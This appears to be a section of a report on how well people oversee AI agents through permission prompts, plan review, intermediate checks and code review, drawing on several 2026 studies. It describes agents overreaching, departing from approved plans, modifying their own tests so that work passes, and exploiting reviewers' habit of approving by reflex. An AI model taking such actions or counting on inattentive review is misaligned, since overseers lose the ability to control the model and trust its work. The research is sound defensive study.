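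An agent's permission prompt resembles the unchanging warning design. The command differs each time, as the list of permissions did in the app store, but the box, the wording and the key that dismisses the prompt stay the same. Developers can also see more prompts in an afternoon than the students saw warnings in a week.

### Out of the loop

People overseeing automation need to understand the task as well as pay attention to it. Researchers call people "out of the loop" when automation has left them unable to follow what is going on well enough to take over. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, gave different amounts of help and then failed. The amount of help ranged from none, with participants making every decision themselves, to full automation, with the system making all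 of them.

Participants who had understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept some control over the decisions lost less of their understanding than those under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference mainly to the shift from working something out to passively receiving it. The participants all had the same information on screen, so showing people more of what a machine is doing doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

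Mitchell and colleagues apply this research to AI agents. They cite evidence that experienced developers overseeing coding agents treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts would miss the deleted expiry check in the login task. A developer who had spent an hour looking for the bug would probably know what the check was for. Mitchell and colleagues also say that developers lose the skills that oversight requires, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Their position paper connects existing studies and has no experiment of its own.

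### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. Researchers nicknamed this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The sharpest change came when the automation went from presenting and analyzing information to choosing actions.

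An AI tool that highlights a suspicious line of code and leaves the fix to the developer is on the safer side of that boundary. A coding agent that diagnoses the fault, chooses a fix and edits the file is well past it, even if the developer must approve the edit.

The location of the boundary is less certain than the overall pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with 30 people, found that having the machine carry out the actions helped operators most in normal operation but hurt their recovery when the automation failed. Letting the machine choose among the options was associated with a better understanding of the situation. By that result, doing the work by hand protects people more than making the choices does, and someone who only approves an agent's proposals lacks that protection.

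Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, raise a more basic challenge. In a reply to another researcher, they agreed that the existing models "may not be descriptive of operator behavior in complex systems" and that the predictions often don't match real work. They did not find the predicted trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), an experiment with nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Merat (2019), summarizing an international working group on driving, similarly wrote that people commonly suggested more automation would reduce drivers' involvement and impair their ability to step in, but that there was no concrete evidence for this at the time.

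Differences between plant operators and laboratory participants could explain the conflict. Operators have years of training, written emergency procedures and colleagues beside them, while a student in a laboratory has had perhaps half an hour of practice on an invented task. Users of agents fall somewhere in between. A professional programmer knows the work as well as an operator knows the plant, but has rarely practiced for an agent's failures and usually supervises it alone. The meta-analysis is a reasonable warning for users of agents, though its numbers would not apply to them.

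### Satisfying the reminder

Car manufacturers have tried to keep drivers attentive by building monitoring systems into the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month. The car's partial automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. If the system detects too little force on the steering wheel, it shows a reminder, followed by more insistent warnings if the driver doesn't respond.

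The drivers got 3,858 reminders and usually silenced them within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. They learned that the car required only a nudge, and after the first week the number of escalated warnings fell by more than half. That drop doesn't show that they had become more attentive, because around the time of the reminders they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel.

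The study, with only 14 drivers and one model of car, is too small to show how common this is, but it shows how a check on attention can fail without anyone deciding to cheat. The car measured force on the wheel as a stand-in for attention, and the drivers learned to supply the force. An agent's permission prompt measures even less, because it registers only a keystroke, which takes a fraction of a second and is the same whether or not the person has read the command. If a company's dashboard shows staff answering every prompt quickly, they could simply have learned to answer without reading.

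### Better agents, lower catch rates

Together, these findings suggest that people will catch a smaller share of an agent's harmful actions as the agent gets better. Reviewers will see more harmless prompts for every harmful one, so they will expect harm less and their minds will wander more. Long runs of good work will encourage them to turn to other tasks. They will also do less of the work themselves and so understand it less. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to see if AI developers fix the obvious ones first.

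A lower catch rate does not by itself mean that the whole arrangement has become less safe. If an agent takes *N* actions, with base rate *b* and catch rate *c*, then

*H* = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*)

harmful actions get through. In Wolfe's experiment, people shown 1,000 images with a target in half of them would miss 7% of 500 targets, or 35. With a target in 1% of the images, they would miss 30% of 10 targets, or 3. They were more than four times as likely to miss any given target, but the number they missed fell by more than 90%.

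The following table uses invented numbers to show when an improvement in the agent is worth the loss of attention.

| Situation | Actions | Harmful actions | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early agent, ordinary reviewer | 10,000 | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Early agent, excellent reviewer | 10,000 | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Better agent, inattentive reviewer | 10,000 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
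| Better agent, no reviewer | 10,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Better agent with ten times the work, inattentive reviewer | 100,000 | 100 | 30% | 70 |

Replacing the early agent with the better one cuts the number of harmful actions that get through from 30 to 7 if the reviewer was ordinary, but raises it from 5 to 7 if the reviewer was excellent. For the same amount of work, more harm gets through only if the reviewer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the base rate of harmful actions falls. If the base rate falls tenfold, a reviewer who used to miss more than 10% of harmful actions will let fewer through than before, even if they now approve every action.

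In the baggage-screening game, real people missed rare items so much more often that a rare item could get through about as many times as a more common one. If an item appears in 1% of searches and players miss it 8% of the time, it gets through 8 times in 10,000 searches. If it appears in 0.15% of searches and they miss it 73% of the time, it gets through 11 times. This comparison is only illustrative, because it combines the frequency at the boundary of each group of items with that group's average miss rate. An item much rarer than 0.15% would get through less often than either.

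The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because people give a better agent more to do. They may also give it riskier work. The formula leaves this out because it gives every harmful action the same weight, whether it is a misdirected email or a deleted customer database.

The lower catch rate also matters when harmful actions suddenly become more common again, for example because of a faulty update or because an attacker has planted instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Suppose the better agent's harmful actions rise from 10 to 100 in 10,000 for a day. A reviewer whose catch rate has fallen to 30% through experience with this agent would miss 70 of them, while one who had kept the habits of the early days would miss 30. The average over the previous months would not show this risk.

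Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that inattention could also make the agents worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If that feedback includes approvals that people gave without reading, training could reward actions that reviewers should have refused. Failures would then start to become more common, and no reviewer would be alert enough to notice.

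## Do people catch a dangerous action when an agent asks permission?

In one experiment published in August 2026, people stopped about 14% of dangerous commands when an agent asked permission. In another published that month, they stopped about 60% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. People let the rest through even though a permission prompt should be one of the easier places to stop a harmful action, because the agent waits for an answer.

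### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

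Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points). A model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with people no longer looking at a warning they have seen many times. However, each tester received only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to swap in the command. People who approve without reading also get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented in the late group.

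In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers, who were a different group, refused harmless prompts. If they also refused 3% of those, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

The 97% approval rate alone cannot show that many users approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. The experiment is much better evidence.

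Another weakness of the test is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose, unlike a developer with customer data or passwords on the machine. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, which would make approving the command a reasonable decision rather than an oversight. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also be more careful than usual. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

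Because each tester had only one trial, the result also does not show whether some people are consistently better at catching dangerous commands. One tester in seven might read every prompt and catch nearly everything, or all of them might read about one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers well could help a company in the first case but not in the second.

It is also unclear how well the testers understood commands. They are "paid professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison quotes. Anthropic does not list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

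Anthropic published the low human catch rate in the announcement that made its model reviewer the default, a decision the finding supported. Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI security, wanted outside confirmation of the announcement's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. He accepted the point about people more readily, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real".

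### An assistant that does more than you asked

Yan tested people who did not work in software, using everyday actions instead of commands. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass the user had not requested.

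Participants used one of three permission designs:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- With model review, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the 44 people in this group.
- With standing rules, 35 people decided in advance how the assistant should handle four kinds of action.

The people who were asked to approve each action caught about 60% of overreach actions and let through 96 of 238 (40.3%). They refused only about 6% of the actions that the tasks required, so they did not catch the overreach by refusing everything.

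| Overreach action | Approved with per-action approval | Approved when a standing rule was "ask" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 31 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 17 of 23 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 15 of 23 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 17 of 29 |
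| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 19 of 31 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 | 15 of 31 |
| All seven | 96 of 238 | 133 of 199 |

Almost everybody approved the call to the airport. Excluding that call, the catch rate with per-action approval rises to 68%. Approving it was arguably not a mistake, since Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even one the person would welcome. Some of the 96 approvals were probably deliberate decisions to accept a helpful extra. That explanation is less convincing for the third of participants who let the assistant read private messages.

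### Standing rules that postponed the decision

The people with standing rules chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. After statistical adjustment, these rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval did, even though people wrote them calmly and in advance.

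Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant requested permission. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "automatically". Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced a prompt, and participants approved 133 of them. In total, the assistant carried out 148 overreach actions, and participants had approved 133 of those when prompted.

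The "ask" rules sent many decisions back to the participants, but protection was worse than with per-action approval, where people got a prompt for every overreach action, because the participants approved more of what they were asked about. They approved 66.8% of those overreach actions, compared with 40.3% in the per-action group. At the lower rate, they would have approved about 80 of the 199. With the 15 that went through automatically, the total would have been 95 of 245, or 39%, almost the same share as with per-action approval.

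Yan says the data cannot show why they approved more. Selection may be part of the reason. Someone who worries about their bank details may choose "never" and get no prompt, which leaves more relaxed people to answer the prompts about private data. Selection cannot be the whole reason, because the 133 approvals alone amount to 54% of all overreach actions in the group. Perhaps people who have just set rules feel they have already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

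The groups were also not entirely random, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The late recruits did not create the difference, which was 25 points in the original sample, though that sample had only 16 people in the standing-rules group.

For private information, "never" would have been the better choice in this experiment, since it would have blocked both overreach actions and no actions the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". But they could not know in advance which actions would come up, and a strict rule can block useful work. Across the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

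Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, even though one let through considerably more overreach. A company would not have discovered this difference by asking users whether they felt in control. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time. Including setup time, participants spent 129 seconds on decisions instead of 142, a difference that could be due to chance.

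### Why 14% in one experiment and 60% in the other?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied requests from an agent across four versions of the prompt. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The players chose to take part, and many probably found the game on the programmers' forum Hacker News, so they are not typical users. But the game recorded about 409,000 decisions, and its commands look like those a coding agent would run.

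| Experiment | Harmful share of prompts | Prompts per person | Preparation | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One per session | 50 or more in some sessions | None reported | 13.6% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 39% | 18 | Eight questions about what an assistant may do | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 12 | Two practice decisions | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most helpful prompt | 50% | 12 | Two practice decisions | 76% |
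| Wauters | About 34% | About 10 per game | A warning about threats | About 66% |

None of these experiments put the participants' own money or data at risk, so the lack of real consequences can't easily explain why the results differ so much.

One possible explanation is the base rate of harmful requests. The testers had met no dangerous command before the planted one, while more than a third of the prompts in the other experiments were harmful, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. But a higher base rate did not help within Yan's experiment. With model review, seven of the ten prompts were overreach, and participants knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who got a prompt for everything, though chance could explain the difference. Once harmful requests are common, making them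 even more common may do little to help people catch them.

The missing figure for harmless prompts would help here. In the threshold model of a reviewer, where each request makes a more or less suspicious impression, the distance between harmful and harmless requests is

*d* = Φ⁻¹(*c*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*),

where *c* is the catch rate, *f* is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Yan's participants with per-action approval had a *d* of about 1.8. If the testers could tell the two kinds apart equally well and were simply more reluctant to refuse anything, a catch rate of 13.6% implies that they refused about 2 in 1,000 harmless prompts. If they instead refused 3%, as ordinary users do, *d* was only about 0.8. They would then have been worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, perhaps because they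 weren't reading them. The experiments used very different requests, so these are only rough estimates, but the number of harmless prompts the testers refused would help to separate reluctance from inattention.

The number of prompts can explain only part of the gap, because the testers caught 17% of dangerous actions even early in a session. But they may already have formed a habit of approving requests in earlier work, which a short experiment with people new to agents would not detect.

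The requests also differed in how easy they were to understand. A reviewer needs technical knowledge to understand a shell command, but not to understand "Read your private messages." Hossain and colleagues show how much the information in a prompt can matter with a scenario in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

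With the ordinary permission prompt, participants caught 45% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. With a version that had the same facts as the log but summarized how they combined, participants caught 76%, though this last gain could be due to chance. They also took longer to decide with the summary than with the ordinary prompt (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and refused more legitimate requests (14% instead of 8%).

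Unclear permission prompts also contribute to problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counted uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which does not show what the script will do.

However, people who are looking for trouble can recognize an obviously destructive command. Players of Wauters's game missed only 11.7% of commands such as one that deletes every file on the machine. If the commands in Anthropic's experiment were as clear as the company says, and the testers were developers, the wording alone probably didn't hide the danger from most of them. The players did much worse on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. They also blocked many harmless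 commands, including 45% of requests to clear out a folder of generated files, and a developer who was that suspicious at work would get little done.

The remaining difference is how participants were prepared. Yan's participants first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of these described something the user had not asked for, such as buying an optional extra, posting a public update or reading private messages. Those five covered every overreach action that came later except one of the seven, the call to the airport, which almost everybody approved. The questions may therefore have taught people what to look for. But the call was also free and potentially useful, so people might have approved it anyway.

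The studies changed nearly everything at once, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. An experiment could test this by giving the same people the same commands and varying only the share of dangerous ones, or only the practice beforehand. Hossain and colleagues suggest varying how often violations occur, and warn that professional reviewers who rarely see one may behave differently from their volunteers.

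The lower figure, 14%, is probably the better guide to how often a developer approving commands for hours would catch a dangerous one. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work and come without warning, and the developer has many prompts to review. The true rate could well be higher than 14%, because the developer has more at stake than a paid tester and knows the project better, but there is much less reason to expect it to reach 60%.

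### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked people who use agents at work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the permission questions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and many apparently do different things at different times. Some check only part of a request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

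Most of them use a few cues to decide how closely to check a request. They take more care when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) or when the request is unexpected (63.6%). They are more willing to approve a request when the agent works in an isolated environment (82.2%) or has clearly limited access (81.3%). These shortcuts are sensible for someone who cannot investigate every request, but they may have lowered the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, since people think they can relax in a test environment.

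The shortcuts fail when a harmful request looks normal. A person who looks closely only at deletions and surprises would approve sending a file to the auditor, because it fits the task, and running `npm run analyze`, because it sounds like something that only reads.

Many respondents also said they would never allow some things, such as access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). Yan's experiment suggests that people may not keep to such limits. Participants with standing rules got prompts for 56 overreach actions that matched something they had earlier answered "never" to, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to change their minds when they saw the particular case, but their earlier answers predicted their decisions poorly.

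Survey answers about attention need similar caution. About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share is probably higher. The respondents were volunteers from professional contacts and online communities and may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

### Repeated approval is poor evidence of preference

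Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions and approve similar requests. This assumes that people approve what they want. The interviews suggest that people also approve requests for other reasons. One developer said that reading and answering each request "really is exhausting." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. A third worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A developer with three hours to deliver work described reading nothing and shipping it once it passed a test.

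Suppose a developer objects to a certain kind of command but, being tired or in a hurry, refuses it only 13.6% of the time, like the testers. If each decision is independent, they have a 48% chance (0.864⁵) of approving five such commands in a row. A developer who agrees with the command would approve all five nearly every time, which makes them only about twice as likely to do so as the one who objects. At the 5% refusal rate seen late in sessions, the developer who objects would approve all five 77% of the time, and an observer could learn almost nothing from the approvals about whether the developer agreed.

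Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign that the user wants automatic approval. The same caution applies to users who turn their own habits into allow-rules, because a rule allows the next command whether or not the user checked the earlier ones carefully.

Refusals can also be hard to interpret. One of the developers interviewed refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a permission prompt should let people say which kind of "no" they mean. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be happy for it to find another way to do the job, or may want it to drop every approach that needs the password.

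## Does reviewing plans, intermediate results or finished code work better?

A permission prompt shows one action with little context. Users can also review an agent's plan before it starts, its results partway through, or its code once it has finished. Users push back most on plans, but approving a plan does little to control what the agent does next. Checks partway through save time when the agent makes an early mistake. A diff is the best place to find a fault in the code, but it doesn't show what else the agent did while writing that code.

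The evidence is thinner than for permission prompts. Researchers have mostly recorded rejection rates, completion times and developers' accounts of their own habits, rather than planting harmful items and measuring how often people stop them.

### Users reject 39% of plans

A plan describes the intended changes in ordinary language, so the reviewer can check whether the agent has understood the task and chosen a sensible approach. Agents often get these things wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

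Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The higher rate is good evidence that people engage with plans rather than approve them by reflex, but it doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to harm. They may prefer another library, want a smaller change, or have thought of a requirement they forgot to mention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described planning as a negotiation over several rounds. One developer would ask the agent, "why do you think we need two classes?" During such a negotiation, developers often reject a plan just to get a revised one.

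A user can also reject a harmful plan without stopping the harm. If the user objected only to a file name, the agent would change the name and leave the harmful step in the next draft.

The two percentages also come from different kinds of work. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for a similar feature, recommends planning when the requirements are unclear or the change is large, and skipping it for obvious fixes. If Claude Code users decide the same way, they mostly see plans when there is a lot to disagree about, while most permission prompts are for routine commands.

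### An approved plan does not bind the agent

An agent can follow its plan and still do harm. In the login task, for example, it could delete the expiry check and appear to have corrected it. A plan detailed enough to reveal the deletion would be nearly as long as the code.

Agents also depart from their plans. Claude Code doesn't check each action against the plan once the user has approved it. The plan is just text in the agent's context, so the agent can lose it, as Summer Yue's agent lost the instruction to wait.

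*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported bugs. The standard instructions gave the agent a plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and then test the fix. One of the four models, GPT-5 mini, usually skipped reproducing the bug. Another mostly kept to the listed tasks but often skipped some or did them out of order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations.

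Those agents were following a plan that somebody else had written. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that wrote their own plans and then carried them out, with nothing enforcing the plans. On a set of real programming tasks, the agents completed every step they had declared, in order, in only 12% to 25% of runs, depending on the model. The share was 33% to 48% for the shortest plans and under 4% for plans of more than ten steps, although few plans were that long.

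This is a strict test, since a single skipped or reordered step counts as a failure. The models were also fairly small, so the percentages may not apply to the best current agents. Agents are sometimes right to depart from a plan, for example when they find out halfway through that the bug is in another file. But the reviewer approved the original plan and may never learn about the new one.

Some developers assume that the agent did what it planned. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several interviewees judged the finished work largely by the plan, because reading a plan takes much less effort than reading code. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, describes others who keep the plan visible throughout the work to guard against drift. One explained that agents are "pretty bad at preserving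 product direction over time".

### When should a person check work in progress?

Checking an agent's work partway through can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. But every check takes time, and most find nothing. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem.

They first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking a trip or editing an image. When something went wrong, the participants usually followed the same routine. They checked whether the latest result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent, and it redid the work from that step on.

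The model built on this routine adds up the time each part takes. Suppose the agent works through *L* steps between two checks and gets each step right with probability *p*. Confirming takes *k* seconds, inspecting one step during diagnosis takes *s* seconds, and redoing one step takes *r* seconds. If the first mistake is at step *m*, the person inspects *m* steps and the agent redoes *L* − *m* + 1. The expected time for the interval, not counting the agent's first attempt, is

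*T*(*L*) = *k* + Σ *p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*)[*ms* + (*L* − *m* + 1)*r*],

where the sum runs over *m* from 1 to *L*. This version leaves out the time spent typing the correction, which is the same wherever the checks are. It also assumes that the agent makes no new mistakes after a correction, which the full model does not.

In this example, a task has six steps, each with a 90% chance of being right. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing one takes 20. If the person checks only at the end and the mistake was in step 1, they inspect one step and the agent redoes all six, which takes 125 seconds. The chance of this is 10%, so it adds 12.5 seconds to the expected time. Adding up the other possibilities in the same way gives the first row of the table.

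| Checks after | Time spent confirming | Expected time lost to mistakes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 6 only | 10 s | 43 s | 53 s |
| Steps 3 and 6 | 20 s | 28 s | 48 s |
| Steps 2, 4 and 6 | 30 s | 22 s | 52 s |
| Every step | 60 s | 15 s | 75 s |

With these numbers, one extra check in the middle is best. Checking every step is worse than checking only at the end, because confirming each step takes more time than it saves. The full model, which works backward from the last step and allows for repeated mistakes, also places the extra check after step 3.

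To test the approach, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a check only at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks and 265 seconds with only the final check, a reduction of 13.54%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

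Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late. The researchers built a mistake into every task they compared, so the time saved would be smaller with an agent that usually succeeds.

### Saving time is not the same as preventing harm

The model minimizes only time. If the agent in the example gets each step right 99% of the time instead of 90%, checking only at the end takes an expected 15 seconds, and adding the check after step 3 raises this to 23. Minimizing time would therefore mean dropping the extra check.

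Now suppose step 4 sends an invoice to a customer, and an invoice based on an earlier mistake takes an hour to sort out. At least one of the first three steps has a 3% chance of being wrong, so skipping the check saves 8 seconds but adds an expected 107 seconds of work later. If the agent were sending private data to a stranger, the loss could not be measured in seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions include losses other than time and require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

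The model also assumes that a person who checks will notice a mistake. In the eight-person study, participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved a hotel that was arguably acceptable. In the other three, participants saw that something was wrong in the cooking game but couldn't find where it had started. In a survey after the main experiment, 83% agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors. This is an opinion, and the experiment's main results are times and preferences rather than how often people caught mistakes.

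*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of error finding, each with 12 people. Participants supervised or reviewed an agent that used a web browser and displayed its plan, its actions and summaries of its work. In the first study, participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In another task, a participant believed the agent's record that it had added three items to a restaurant order, although the cart contained only two.

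The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Twelve participants are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern is worrying because a clearer record could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

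Helping to write the plan does not seem to solve this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users edited an agent's plan before it acted. According to a summary by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, this involvement did not lead to appropriate trust, though the experiment used GPT-3.5, a much older model.

### What developers check in finished code

Unlike a plan, a diff shows what the agent actually did to the code, including the four lines it deleted in the login task.

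The main difficulty is the amount of code. A developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, that is 25 to 50 hours of review a week. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

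Many developers rely on tests instead, and some of those Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that developers could treat the code as a "complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the product needed. This is reasonable, but such complete coverage is hard to achieve. In the login task, all three tests pass because nobody wrote one for an expired token. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* adds that agents may modify their own tests, in which case a pass may show only that the code satisfies the agent's version of the tests.

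Not everybody takes these shortcuts. Another interviewee said of serious engineering work, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The same developers often checked prototypes much less. The interviews show which habits exist but not how common they are now, because most of the 17 interviewees worked at one large technology company and the interviews date from the summer of 2025.

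Interviewees also said that after asking an agent to fix one problem, they had to reread the whole change because the agent might have altered something else. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that, across 278,790 review conversations, reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. Having to reread each change may partly explain the extra rounds, but the AI-generated code could also have had more faults, or reviewers could have been more suspicious of it.

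### Whose name is on the pull request?

Much agent-written code is merged without a recorded human review. How much feedback it gets seems to depend heavily on whose account submitted it. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same projects and period.

| Who opened the pull request | Share merged | Merged ones with no review or comment from another person |
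| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent, from a bot account | 55% | 1.7% |
| A person working with an agent | 81% | 79.0% |
| A person, with no sign of an agent | 83% | 19.8% |

People nearly always responded to work that an agent submitted under its own name, and they rejected almost half of it. Other people usually said nothing when a person submitted work done with an agent. The contrast was greatest for newcomers, who had no earlier code in the project. Their merged pull requests averaged 5.52 reviews without an agent and 0.15 with one.

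Reviewers may assume that a person who submits an agent's code has already checked it, but the figures don't prove this. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easy tasks that need little discussion, though they did not compare the tasks. The type of account also affects the count, as in Amplifying's index, because a developer's comments count as outside feedback only if the agent submits the work from a bot account. Some of the 79% may therefore have had as much human attention as the changes in the first row.

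### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers can review an agent's code carefully and still approve the commands it runs with little scrutiny. Wu and colleagues asked 202 developers about both, and 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of those 105, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the less careful code reviewers, the share was 67%.

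The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the survey is too small to rule out a moderate link between the two habits. But developers who review code carefully clearly don't always approve requests carefully. Requests for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools got the least scrutiny, with 36% of developers often approving them without a close look. Even for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, 21% often did the same.

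One specific habit did go with more caution. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

- reading passwords and other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or proprietary data
- changing production systems or the settings that control releases
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. It is also possible that people who look at diffs are more careful in general, but then we would expect careful code reviewers as a group to show the same pattern, and they didn't.

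Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and the survey found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate, such as restricting what the agent could access. Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

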